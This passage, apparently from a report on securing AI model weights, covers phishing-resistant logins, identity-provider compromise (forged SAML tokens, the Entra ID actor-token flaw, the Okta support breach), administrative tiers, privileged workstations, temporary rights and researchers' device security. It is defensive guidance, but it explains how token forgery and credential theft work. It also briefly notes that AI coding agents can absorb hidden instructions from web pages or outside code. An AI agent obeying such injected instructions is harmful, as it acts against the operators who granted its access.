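5. The system notifies the employee and the security team through separate channels. The employee carries one key and locks the other in an office safe.

If the employee loses one key, the security team cancels it at once, and the employee logs in with the other to register a replacement. NIST advises treating a lost key as stolen.

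Losing both authenticators is dangerous because the user must then go through account recovery, which NIST's *B.5 Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, a guide to the previous edition, already called a weak point. Under the 2025 rules, an account that can log in at AAL3 can still be recovered under the AAL2 rules, unless the company originally verified the person at NIST's highest identity level. In that case, recovery requires a biometric comparison with a sample from the first in-person session. A developer that advertises AAL3 logins may therefore have an easier recovery process than the name suggests.

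Employees should not be able to recover access to the weights remotely. The security team suspends the account and ends its sessions. The employee returns in person, and two people who did not receive the request compare the photograph and fingerprint. The employee then registers two new keys, and access to the weights stays off for another 24 hours while the team contacts the employee's manager. Someone who loses both keys abroad can't reach the weights until they get home. This is inconvenient, but an impostor would try to use any exception made for travelers.

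### Checking that no weaker path remains

An assessor should test these paths with volunteer accounts that have the same settings as real ones but cannot reach the weights.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Open a relay site on a lookalike address | The browser offers no key for the real site |
| Log in with a browser that claims not to support security keys | The site refuses and offers no code or password |
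| Start a device-code login and enter the code | The login service blocks it |
| Create an app-specific password or connect an old mail program | Both fail |
| Register a synced passkey, then a software imitation of a security key | The server rejects both |
| Copy a session cookie and an access token to another computer | The token fails at once; the cookie fails at once or within minutes |
| Call the help desk as an employee who has lost both keys | Staff refuse to reset the login and alert the security team |
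| End a user's sessions centrally | Every application logs the user out within the promised time |

The assessor also needs a complete list of accounts, including dormant accounts, contractors' accounts, emergency accounts and accounts that programs use, with the login methods each one accepts. Midnight Blizzard entered through a test account that had no second factor, which a check of ordinary employees' logins would have missed. Programs can't touch a security key, so each of their accounts needs a named owner, a short-lived credential tied to one machine, and a record of when someone last replaced that credential.

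## The identity provider as a single point of failure

A company can protect every account with a hardware key and still have them all compromised at once, because most of its applications don't check the key themselves. They rely on an identity provider to check it and accept the tokens the provider signs. An intruder who controls the provider, or just its token-signing key, can log in to those applications as anyone.

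### How single sign-on works

Single sign-on lets an employee log in once and then use many applications:

1. The employee opens an application, such as the code repository, which sends the browser to the identity provider.
2. The provider checks the employee's login, for example with a hardware key.
3. The provider writes a token that names the employee, the application and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key.
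4. The browser delivers the token to the application.
5. The application checks the signature with the provider's public key, confirms that the token is meant for it and has not expired, and lets the employee in.

In most large systems, the application doesn't contact the provider at step 5. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft of U.S. government guidance, explains that this suits big networks but makes a token hard to cancel before it expires.

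The Storm-0558 intrusion showed that the application can verify which key signed a token, but not who used the key. Someone with a copy of the key can skip the first three steps and sign a token in any employee's name, and the provider will have no record of a login.

### A stolen signing key

*Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017) showed how to forge login tokens in SAML, a common standard for single sign-on. Its example was AD FS, Microsoft's identity provider software, which companies run on their own servers. An intruder who controls the account that AD FS runs under can export the signing key, even without administrator rights over the whole network. A tool that Reiner released then creates and signs a token with whatever user name, permissions and expiry time the intruder chooses, and some applications accept the token even if the user does not exist.

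Second factors don't stop this, and neither does changing the victim's password. Amazon's cloud rejects SAML tokens issued more than five minutes earlier, but an intruder with the key can always sign a new one. The attack ends only when the company replaces the key, which Reiner warned did not happen automatically. The Russian group behind the SolarWinds compromise forged SAML tokens in 2020.

No software update prevents forgery with a stolen signing key, because every system is working as designed. The clearest sign of a forgery is a login at an application with no matching login at the provider, and someone has to compare the two logs to find it. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo describes attacks with a stolen signing key as much harder to detect and deal with.

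### A flaw in the provider

A flaw in the provider's own code can have the same effect as a stolen key. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw (CVE-2025-55241) in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organizations. It could have let him become an administrator of almost any organization that used Entra ID, as he describes in *One Token to rule them all* (2025).

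When one Microsoft service acts for a user in another, it may present a signed "actor token" together with an unsigned statement naming the user. An old interface for managing Entra ID did not check that both came from the same organization. An attacker could therefore have taken three steps, which Mollema tried only on his own test organizations:

1. Request an actor token in an organization the attacker controls.
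2. Attach a statement naming a user in the victim organization. This takes the organization's identifier, which is public, and the user's internal number, which the attacker could guess within minutes or hours.
3. Look up the victim's Global Administrators, who have the highest level of access, and name one of them in a new statement.

The attacker could then create accounts, give them any rights, and reach the organization's mail and its servers in Microsoft's cloud. Stricter login rules could not have prevented this, because such rules did not apply to actor tokens. Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes were usually logged, but the entries looked like the real administrator's work, except that one field contained the name of a Microsoft service. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists the maximum severity score of 10.

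Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on July 17. It may have been open for 20 months or more by then, because Practical 365's *Death by Token* says it went undetected throughout Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, which began in November 2023.

Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers cannot confirm this, because they had no log of what anyone read through the old interface.

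Some governments use separate versions of Microsoft's cloud that sign tokens with their own keys. Mollema thinks an attack from the public cloud probably could not have reached them, though he was unable to test this. If he is right, the separate keys would have protected those governments from a flaw nobody knew about.

### A breach of the support desk

Okta provides single sign-on to more than 18,000 organizations. When a customer has a technical problem, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of browser activity. These files can contain session cookies and tokens, as Okta (2023) explained when it announced its breach.

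From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to Okta's support system through a service account, which is an account that a program uses. According to the company's report, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), an Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's password was saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the employee's personal account or device.

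The intruder opened files from 134 customers and used session tokens in some of them to take over sessions at five. The intruder did not breach the main login service, and the customers' strong logins did not help because the stolen sessions had already passed the login check. According to Krebs on Security (2023), the intruder could use the tokens to change customer accounts, for example by adding authorized users.

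On September 29, the password company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta, which suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. On October 2, the security company BeyondTrust reported an attack and, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach*, told Okta that Okta was probably the source. Okta searched its records of opened support cases and found nothing, because the intruder had gone directly to a "Files" tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. Okta found those entries only after BeyondTrust supplied a suspicious IP address on October 13, and it shut off the account the intruder had used four days later.

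The damage was wider than Okta first thought. In November, it reported that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users. That month, an intruder also used credentials stolen in this breach to get into Cloudflare's wiki and source code.

Such support tools remain a target. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that the company, which also sells single sign-on, is investigating unauthorized access to an internal tool used by its sales and customer-facing teams.

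### A rogue administrator

An administrator of the identity provider can get access to the weights without stealing credentials. They can add their own account to the group with access, register a new hardware key in an engineer's name, or relax the login rules for an hour. A state could recruit the administrator or take over their session. ITPro's *Everything we know so far about Okta’s data breach* reports that the attack on BeyondTrust came through one of the company's own Okta administrator accounts.

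The provider's log records these changes, but they look like routine work. Requiring a second administrator's approval helps, as long as no single administrator can turn the requirement off.

### Why companies centralize logins anyway

A single identity provider lets a company require hardware keys everywhere, close a departing employee's accounts in one step and see all logins in one log. Without it, each application has its own passwords and rules, and administrators can easily overlook an application.

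Requiring strong logins at the identity provider also works against common attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* (2026) describes callers who pose as support staff and send employees to fake single sign-on pages. Okta says the attackers' tools could not get past phishing-resistant logins.

The same convenience helps an intruder who gets in. In 2025, attackers took over one account in the University of Pennsylvania's single sign-on system and used it to reach the university's private network, SharePoint files and several business systems. SC Media's *University of Pennsylvania breach highlights SSO security risks* reports that they stole data on 1.2 million people.

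Central identity adds little benefit and a lot of risk for the weights. At most 170 people need direct access under RAND's ceilings, so a security team can maintain that list by hand. If the enclave accepts the main provider's tokens, all of that provider's administrators could give themselves access without being counted among the 170. So could some of the vendor's staff if the company rents the service.

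A developer should therefore use central identity for ordinary work and keep the enclave's logins separate.

### Separating the enclave

The table lists six measures and what they cost the people who have to work with them.

| Measure | How it works | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate identity root** | The enclave accepts tokens only from its own small provider, with its own signing key, administrators and user list | A second login; staff must remove leavers in two places and maintain another critical system |
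| **Signing keys in hardware modules** | The key never leaves a device built to hold it | Spare modules and rehearsed backups; if every module fails, nobody can log in |
| **A second credential the provider cannot issue** | The enclave's gateway also checks a hardware key that staff registered there in person | Another enrollment; a lost key means a trip to the office |
| **Local checks of device and approval** | The gateway keeps its own list of permitted machines and approvers' public keys | A replacement laptop doesn't work until someone updates the list |
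| **Short token life** | Tokens expire within an hour | Repeated logins; long jobs need credentials of their own |
| **Offline emergency accounts** | Logins for repairing the system sit in safes | Regular drills, and a delay while two people reach the safes |

The separate root has to be separate in every respect. If its administrators can reset their passwords through company email, an intruder who controls the main provider can read the reset message. The enclave should not accept the main provider's tokens for any purpose, including read-only dashboards.

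Running a second provider also brings risks, because a small team may neglect it. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, found that Keycloak, an open-source provider that companies can host themselves, still seemed to have automatic replacement of signing keys on its to-do list in January. A developer that chose such software would have to build that feature or replace the keys by hand, which is how Microsoft came to forget its 2016 key.

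Hardware modules prevent an intruder from copying the signing key, but not from using it. An intruder who controls the provider's server can send forged tokens to the module and get them back signed. However, the forgeries stop when the security team removes the intruder, whereas a copied key works until the team replaces it. The second credential protects against these forgeries because the gateway would refuse a forged token if the intruder lacked the hardware key.

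Short token lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a copied token, but an intruder who can sign tokens can make new ones. Short lifetimes are still worth using, since eight 15-second logins a day take a user only two minutes. For the most sensitive actions, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest considering tokens that work only once.

The enclave can also check every request against a central record of open sessions. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that this design is usually considered more secure, because staff can end a session immediately. It has mainly been a poor fit for large, decentralized systems, but the enclave has only 170 users.

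The final version of the government guidance came out on September 15, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* reports that the guidance limits tokens to one hour and recommends that agencies replace signing keys for high-impact systems at least every 90 days, keep these keys in hardware-backed or isolated storage, and sign tokens in an isolated environment. The guidance is voluntary, but an enclave for model weights should meet at least this standard. Ninety days is a long time for a state to hold a stolen key, and in their draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommended a maximum of 30 days for keys that a cloud provider uses for several customers.

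### Emergency accounts

If the enclave's identity provider breaks, administrators may be unable to log in to repair it, so companies keep emergency accounts that work without the provider. These accounts are attractive to intruders because they have broad rights, skip the usual checks and are rarely used.

A safer arrangement would be two accounts, each with a hardware key in one safe and its PIN in another, with no single person able to open both safes. The accounts should work only from a console inside the building, and any login should alert the security team through a channel independent of the provider. Staff should test the accounts every few months to catch problems such as a dead battery or a forgotten PIN before the accounts are needed, and change the PINs after each use.

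These accounts should be able to repair the identity system, cancel credentials and shut down servers, but not decrypt the weights. An outage would then interrupt research or customer service for longer, perhaps several hours at night. The restriction is worth the longer interruption because without it, anyone who obtained the contents of two safes could bypass every approval rule.

### If an attacker controls the main provider

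Suppose an attacker fully controls a developer's main identity provider and can sign any token, edit any account and delete its logs. In a flat design, the enclave, the approval tool and the key service all accept the provider's tokens. The attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker logs in as one of the 20 people allowed to copy the weights and requests a copy.
2. They log in as a second engineer and as the chief information security officer, and approve it. If approvals require hardware keys registered with the provider, they first register their own keys to both accounts.
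3. They log in as an administrator of the key service and add their own program to the approved list, so the service gives it the key to the weights.
4. They start sending the weights out.

The hardware output cap still works against an attacker who controls the identity provider, because nobody can change it by logging in. Under RAND's example, taking 100 GB over the network would still require two years. But the attacker could forge the paperwork for moving a copy to a new data center, and honest employees might then carry the weights out on a drive. Two-person approval, attestation and the drive procedure all fail because they depend on the same identity provider.

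The separated design uses all six measures:

| What the attacker wants | Flat design | Separated design |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, chat and documents | Can read everything | Can read everything |
| Source code | Can read and change it | Can read and change it, but the enclave rejects code without reviewers' own signatures |
| Employees' office laptops | Can install software through the management system | The same |
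| A login to the enclave | Can enter as anyone | The enclave refuses the token |
| Approval for a copy | Can forge every approval | Cannot sign with the approvers' keys |
| The key to the weights | Can change the key service's policy | Cannot log in to the key service |
| The logs | Can delete them all | Can delete only those outside the enclave |

In the separated design, the attacker can still do serious damage by stealing research ideas and the model's architecture, and by locking the whole company out of its email during the incident response. So the security team needs a way to reach people without company accounts, even if it is only a printed list of phone numbers.

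Three routes to the weights also remain. First, if engineers enter the enclave from their office laptops, the attacker can install malware on them and wait for a real login. Second, if the build system relies on the main provider to establish who reviewed a change, the attacker can pose as a reviewer and approve malicious code, so the build system should check signatures made with keys registered in the enclave. Third, the attacker could write to enclave staff from a manager's real account and ask them to register a new key urgently, so staff should register keys only in person.

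An assessor can use two tests to look for hidden links between the enclave and the main identity provider. In the first, the main provider issues a valid token for a made-up enclave administrator, and the assessor presents it to every enclave service. Every service should refuse it. In the second, the developer disconnects the enclave from the main provider for a day. If logins, approvals or alerts stop working, some part of the enclave still depends on that provider.

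## Administrators: separate tiers, dedicated workstations and temporary rights

Even if the enclave is separated from the company's main identity provider, an attacker can still target the enclave's own administrators. Their accounts are the shortest path to the weights because their job is to change the controls. A thief with an administrator's account may be able to change the approval rule and the key service's list of approved programs, both of which would still restrict a thief with a researcher's account. ETSI's *Privileged Access Workstations; Part 3* (2026), a European standard for the computers that administrators use, warns that intruders with administrative rights can often also tamper with the logs.

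Administrators are also easy to leave out when counting the people with access to the weights, a number RAND caps. The person who maintains the servers' management controllers, for example, may not be on any list of those people. RAND doesn't mention administrative tiers or dedicated workstations by name at SL3 or SL4. Its closest requirements are that nobody has persistent access (SL3) and that sensitive devices run stripped-down operating systems (SL4). A developer has to take the rest from general security guidance.

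### Tiers and the clean source principle

A tier is a group of systems that would let an attacker do similar damage. The *Privileged users security policy* of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses four tiers. Control of a Tier 0 system gives control of the whole organization. Tier 1 covers critical data, applications and cloud services, Tier 2 covers particular support applications, and Tier 3 covers limited jobs such as resetting passwords.

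Sorting systems into tiers achieves little unless the developer also prevents systems in less trusted tiers from controlling those in more trusted ones. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* calls this restriction the clean source principle: everything that a system's security depends on must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself.

Control also passes along a chain. If a laptop can control a server that controls the key service, it can control the key service too. For the same reason, password resets belong in Tier 3 only if the help desk cannot reset an administrator's password. Otherwise, the help desk controls Tier 0.

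### Sorting an AI laboratory's systems

Three tiers are enough for protecting weights. Tier 0 contains anything that can change who or what can read the weights, Tier 1 contains the company's other important systems, and Tier 2 contains the rest. The placements in the table are judgments based on the clean source principle.

| System | Tier | What an attacker could do with it | Link that often breaks the scheme |
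|---|---|---|---|
| **Enclave's identity server** | 0 | Log in to the enclave as anyone | An ordinary file server holds its backups, including secret keys |
| **Key store** | 0 | Release the weights key to their own program | An engineer keeps a recovery key in a password manager |
| **Cluster scheduler** (assigns programs to servers) | 0 if it manages servers that hold weights | Start a program beside the weights | One scheduler also runs ordinary research jobs, with the same administrators |
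| **Hypervisor** (divides a server into virtual machines) | 0 if it hosts the enclave | Read the virtual machines' memory, unless a TEE protects it | The console for office servers also controls the enclave's |
| **Management controllers** | 0 on servers that hold weights | Replace a server's operating system | The office network can reach them |
| **Build system** | 0 if it signs code for the enclave | Sign malicious code | It also builds experimental code that nobody has reviewed |
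| **Researchers' laptops** | 2 | Use the researcher's accounts | A laptop stores an administrator's login |
| **AI coding agents** | 2 | Do whatever the agent's credentials allow | The agent runs under an administrator's account |

The company's main identity provider belongs in Tier 0 if the enclave accepts its tokens, and so does every laptop that can administer the provider. Otherwise, the provider belongs in Tier 1.

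Backup, update and monitoring software is a risk because it has to reach every machine. Many security monitoring tools can run commands on the servers they monitor, so whoever controls a tool's console can control those servers. The developer can run a separate copy of these tools for Tier 0 or choose tools that only send data out.

A security team can find such links by listing everything that can change the key store, then everything that can change those systems, and so on until the list stops growing. The list may be long. Microsoft says most companies have many thousands of these control relationships, some of them circular, and that attackers often search them with automated tools.

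Programs' access rights need the same scrutiny as people's. Midnight Blizzard reached Microsoft's corporate mail through a test application that had rights in a more important environment. Microsoft has since reduced its own applications' rights, for example by letting a program read specific SharePoint sites instead of all of them (Microsoft, 2025).

An AI coding agent belongs in Tier 2, even if it runs on a trusted machine, because it may read web pages or outside code that contain hidden instructions. It can still draft a change for Tier 0, as long as an administrator reads the draft and makes the change. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026) applies its rules on identifying, authorizing and monitoring users to AI agents.

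### LastPass: how a home computer opened the backups

LastPass sells a password manager that stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022, an attacker stole backups of its customer database, including the vaults. The most detailed account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, which fined the company £1.2 million.

LastPass kept the backups in Amazon's cloud. Copying them in readable form required three keys: an access key for the cloud storage, a storage key that encrypted the backups, and a third key that decrypted the storage key. Four senior engineers kept the third key in their work vaults.

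The theft took two intrusions:

1. **August 11:** An alert exposed an attacker who had taken over a developer's company laptop. The attacker had copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which contained the storage key in encrypted form.
2. **August 12:** An attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a media program the engineer used privately. The attacker installed a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password.
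3. **The same day:** The attacker got past the second login factor with a stolen cookie that marked the computer as trusted. The engineer's work vault held the two missing keys.
4. **August 16 to 18:** LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys. It believed the storage key was still safe because the key that decrypted it was stored elsewhere.
5. **August 19 to September 22:** The attacker opened the vault again on three days and copied the backups.

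Amazon's monitoring raised another alert on October 15, more than three weeks after the copying ended. The alert went to an email list made up mostly of staff at LastPass's sister company, and it took 18 days to reach LastPass's security team.

LastPass required a company laptop for remote access to its internal network, but engineers could open their work vaults over the internet from any computer. The engineer's vault held keys to the company's most valuable data, so it belonged in Tier 0, yet a home computer running a media server could control it. LastPass also let employees link their personal and work vaults under one master password. Without the link, the attacker would have had to wait for the engineer to type the work password.

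The ICO concluded that allowing only company devices would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it. The first intrusion had in fact come through a company laptop. LastPass banned linked vaults for employees in May 2023 and finished giving all staff company mobile devices at the end of 2024.

The attacker took the encrypted vaults of about 1.2 million people in Britain alone. The ICO found no evidence that anyone had decrypted them. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports an investigator's finding that thieves took $12.38 million in cryptocurrency from LastPass users over two days in December 2024. A thief with a copy of a vault can keep guessing a weak master password for years, though the finding doesn't prove that the passwords used in these thefts came from the stolen vaults.

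### A dedicated administrative workstation

LastPass's engineer needed a computer used only for administration. Microsoft's *Use privileged access workstations* describes such a machine as protected from the internet and able to run only the required administration programs. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes an ordinary business computer as one on which users can run any application and visit any website.

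For an AI developer's Tier 0, the workstation could look like this:

| | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Programs** | Administration tools; a local copy of the manuals | Email, chat, office software, coding agents |
| **Network** | The management network for Tier 0 | The internet and the office network |
| **Accounts** | The employee's administrator account, with a hardware key | The same employee's everyday account |
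| **Changes to the machine** | Updates from a Tier 0 server | Installation of software by the person using it |
| **Files** | Small text files through a checked transfer system | USB sticks, Word files and PDFs |

ETSI requires developers to build these workstations from new machines, because a used laptop could already be infected. Developers must also set them up on an isolated network and connect them only after locking them down. From then on, administrators must do all high-risk work from these workstations. ETSI adds that a company still needs them even if it has adopted zero trust, a design in which being on the internal network does not by itself give a user access.

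Administrators sometimes have to bring in a configuration file or send out an error log, so file transfers need a separate system. ETSI calls for a login before each transfer, a scan for malicious content, and a full record. It prefers simple formats such as JSON to complex ones such as PDF, which are harder to check. It recommends hardware controls, where feasible, for organizations facing serious threats.

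Under SL4, the workstation also has to be a fixed machine inside the enclave, because RAND allows only simple requests to the model through the enclave's interfaces, which rules out remote administration. Administrators therefore have to go to the enclave to make repairs. A developer that allows remote administration departs from SL4 and needs to protect the remote workstation as carefully as the enclave.

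The workstation will annoy administrators because they can no longer paste commands from a website. ETSI warns that people find workarounds when a design doesn't fit their work, so the developer should watch how administrators do their jobs before choosing the tools. It should also keep spare machines ready, so that administrators whose workstations break during an outage aren't tempted to use an office laptop.

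### Why a virtual machine on a laptop is not equivalent

A virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, can't be more trustworthy than the machine it runs on. A developer may suggest running the administration tools in a VM on an everyday laptop to avoid carrying two computers. But the laptop's operating system controls the VM, so malware on the laptop can record the administrator's typing and screen, and enter commands.

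A remote connection from the laptop to a secure server has the same weakness. Based on its investigations of real incidents, Microsoft says that access-management products do not protect against it, though some companies sell them for that purpose.

The reverse arrangement, in which a locked-down computer runs email and a browser in a VM, is safer because the trusted system controls the less trusted one. QubesOS, one of RAND's examples of a stripped-down system, separates tasks this way. An attacker with a zero-day in the VM software could still break out of the browser's VM into the trusted system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system management* (2025) therefore calls separate physical computers the most secure approach. Few people administer Tier 0, so giving each of them a second computer costs little.

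### Temporary rights

Even with a clean workstation, an administrator rarely needs full rights all day. Kumar and Shin (2018), in *Enforcing Zero Standing Access*, make Microsoft's case against standing access, meaning rights that an account holds all the time. With just-in-time access, an account has no special rights until someone approves a task:

1. **Request:** The administrator names the server, the task and the time needed, such as two hours to replace a failed network card's driver.
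2. **Approval:** A second person checks that the task is real and that the requested rights are no broader than it requires.
3. **Temporary right:** The access system issues a credential that works only for that server, from that administrator's workstation, for two hours.
4. **Recorded session:** The connection passes through a gateway, which records every command and sends the record to storage that no administrator can edit.
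5. **Expiry:** After two hours, the gateway ends the session and cancels the credential, even if the work is unfinished.

The fifth step often fails, because many systems check a right only at login and leave an open session running. An attacker can also use two hours of access to create a permanent account, as Midnight Blizzard did when it added its own applications. The access system should therefore compare the server's accounts and settings before and after each session and reverse any change that the request didn't cover.

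Organizations also need to log their outside service providers' access, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends keeping these logs in a way that prevents the providers from altering them.

The access system can give anyone rights, so it belongs in Tier 0. Changes to its rules need the same approval as access to the weights. The system also has to keep working during an outage, because otherwise administrators would need an emergency account.

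### How much exposure this removes

Twenty administrators with permanent rights hold those rights for a combined 175,200 hours a year (20 × 24 × 365). If each had rights for only four hours a week, the total would be 4,160 hours (20 × 4 × 52), about 98 percent less.

The risk falls by less than 98 percent, because an attacker can choose when to act. If the 20 administrators' hours of active rights are independent and spread evenly over the week, at least one of them has active rights about 38 percent of the time, so an attacker who has compromised all of them would rarely have to wait long.

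Forgotten program accounts can also undo most of the gain. Ten such accounts with permanent rights add 87,600 hours of access a year, 21 times the administrators' new total. Programs often need access at night when nobody is present, so their rights should cover one task on one machine and start only when it is due.

### An attacker already on the workstation

Temporary rights work best against an attacker who steals a credential and tries it later from another machine. An attacker with malware on the administrator's workstation can wait for an approved session and add commands to it, so the approval, hardware key and time limit are all genuine. If the administrator works on the system once a week, the attacker waits at most a week. Even a short session may be long enough, because changing a policy may take only seconds.

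At LastPass, the attacker waited in much the same way. According to the company's statement in TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*, the keylogger captured the master password after the engineer had completed the second login step. Temporary keys would still have helped, because the attacker used keys from the vault to copy backups for nearly five weeks. If each key had expired after four hours, the attacker would have needed a new approval to continue.

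Three measures limit what a waiting attacker can do. The approved right can cover a single command, such as restarting one service, instead of full control of the server. The gateway can hold dangerous commands, such as a change to the key service's policy, until a second person confirms them on another device. Security staff can compare the workstation's log with the server's. ETSI points out that these workstations are used for so few tasks that any unexpected activity suggests a mistake or an intruder.

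ETSI acknowledges that using dedicated workstations means trusting the person who logs in. If an administrator is working for the thief, the developer has to rely on the second approver and the people who review the recordings.

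## Protecting researchers' devices and travel

A dedicated workstation stays in the building, but its users go home, read private email and travel to conferences. RAND warns that attackers may target employees' devices elsewhere if the premises are well secured.

### AI staff as targets

In May 2024, someone claiming to be a ChatGPT user emailed fewer than ten people, asking for help with a technical problem described in an attachment. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* says all of them appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organization. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) later described emails sent to OpenAI employees that month, with an attachment of the same name. Opening the file inside the attachment would have displayed a list of error messages while installing SugarGh0st, Windows malware that can record typing, take screenshots and copy files.

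OpenAI says its security controls kept the emails out of employees' corporate accounts. But the group also emailed personal accounts, which company filters don't cover. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside tip and suspects the group is based in China. Proofpoint could not confidently link the campaign to a particular state goal, but thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI.

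The same group asked ChatGPT for variations on a job-recruitment message. Fake job offers suit this kind of attack because engineers have reason to hide them from their employer and reply from their own computers. In 2023, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that operatives it linked to North Korea had interviewed software developers and got them to run code containing malware.

A more recent campaign targeted people who work on AI policy. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that a China-aligned group posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February and wrote to a think-tank analyst about the military's use of Claude. In July, it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. The group sent a link only to people who replied to its first email, and the link led to a relay page that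 could capture their login.

NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers* reports that one target, Alex Engler, noticed subtle inconsistencies and asked others in the field about the message. It also reports Proofpoint's view that the group was interested in U.S. policymaking as well as technology. None of these campaigns is known to have sought model weights, but they show that capable groups pick out individuals in AI and write to them by name.

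### Spyware that needs no click

Some spyware can infect even a careful employee's phone because it doesn't require the user to do anything. In June 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that someone had infected dozens of its employees' iPhones. Each phone received an invisible iMessage and automatically processed the malicious attachment. The attack used four zero-day vulnerabilities, and the spyware could record sound and copy stored passwords. Kaspersky discovered it after noticing unusual traffic on its office Wi-Fi. Restarting a phone removed the spyware, but the attackers could reinfect it by sending another message.

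An infected private phone can also endanger a clean work laptop beside it. RAND cites a 2023 experiment in which a phone's microphone picked up typing sounds clearly enough to identify passwords with high probability. Home computers pose a similar risk. An attacker reached LastPass's backups through a media server that an engineer ran at home.

Other attacks require someone to get close to the device or control the network it uses.

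| Route | How it works | Evidence | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious cable** | A chip hidden in the cable lets an attacker control the computer remotely | RAND found such cables on sale for $180 | Own cables; software that blocks unapproved USB devices |
| **Malicious charger** | The charger imitates the user's taps to approve its own access to the phone's files | Researchers in Graz, Austria, did this in 2025 with phones from eight makers; confirmed attacks on travelers are rare | Own charger in a wall socket |
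| **Hotel room** | An intruder copies the encrypted drive, and a hidden camera records the password | RAND cites several flaws in hotel locks that let researchers open rooms | Keeping the device at hand; storing little on it |
| **Hostile network** | A fake hotspot or a real phone company redirects the phone to a page that installs spyware | The Citizen Lab found this used against an Egyptian politician on a Vodafone Egypt connection in 2023 | Encrypted connections; updates before departure |

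### Hardened laptops and phones

RAND requires stripped-down devices for sensitive access at SL4, such as Chromebooks and computers running QubesOS. A Chromebook checks at startup that nobody has altered its operating system, and most work on it happens in a browser. SugarGh0st is Windows malware, so it would not have run on a Chromebook. QubesOS suits people who need more local tools, though it takes longer to learn.

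For phones, the most useful setting is Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022. It blocks most kinds of message attachments, turns off some complex web features, and refuses wired connections while the phone is locked. There is some evidence that it works:

- In 2023, the Citizen Lab reported that Lockdown Mode had warned some targets of an attack with spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. It saw no successful use of that attack on phones with the mode on.
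- Later that year, Apple confirmed to the Citizen Lab that the mode blocked another NSO attack, which needed no click.
- In March 2026, Google described a set of iPhone attack tools that stopped running if it found Lockdown Mode turned on.

This doesn't prove that Lockdown Mode stops every attack, because successful spyware may go unnoticed. Turning it on also doesn't remove malware already on a phone. In 2023, researchers at the security company Jamf showed that such malware could make a phone appear to be in Lockdown Mode when it wasn't.

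Android's Advanced Protection, which Google added in 2025, similarly blocks apps from unknown sources, connections to old 2G networks and, while the phone is locked, new USB connections. It is almost three years newer, and there is less public evidence of attacks it has stopped.

Recent phones also have hardware protection against memory errors, which many spyware attacks exploit to read or change data that a program should not touch. The phone gives each small block of memory a 4-bit tag and puts the same tag in the address that the program uses to reach it. If the tags don't match, the processor stops the program. With 16 possible tags, an attacker who guesses blindly succeeds about one time in 16, and a wrong guess usually causes a crash that investigators can study.

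Google's Pixel phones have supported memory tagging since 2023, and Apple built an always-on version into the iPhone 17 in 2025. Apple says its researchers could not rework earlier real-world attacks to get around it. Outside researchers showed in 2024 that an attacker could discover the tags on a Pixel 8 within seconds, and Apple says its design addresses this weakness. Tagging does not stop attacks that don't involve memory errors, such as a fake login page.

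A state will sometimes compromise even hardened devices, so no general-purpose laptop should have access to the weights. If laptops can only send prompts through the enclave's fixed-function interface, an intruder who takes one over can prompt the model but can't copy its weights, although the researcher's mail and code are still exposed.

### What officers may do at the border

Hardening a device doesn't help much if an officer can demand the passcode. In 2017, U.S. border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on his way home from Chile. According to RAND, they pressured him into letting them search his NASA-issued phone.

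A 2018 directive by U.S. Customs and Border Protection sets the main American rules for searching devices at the border. An officer may look through any traveler's device without suspicion. To copy or analyze its contents with other equipment, officers need a senior manager's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a legal violation or a national security concern. They may examine only data stored on the device, not in the cloud. Under the directive, officers must protect business secrets, but such secrets aren't exempt from a search.

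Officers cannot refuse entry to a U.S. citizen for withholding a passcode, but they can keep the device, ordinarily for up to five days. They may turn away a foreign visitor who withholds one. Device searches are uncommon. There were about 47,000 in fiscal 2024, or roughly one for every 9,000 arriving travelers. Courts disagree about when officers need a warrant. In 2021, a federal appeals court in Boston upheld warrantless searches, but some trial judges in New York have since required warrants for phones.

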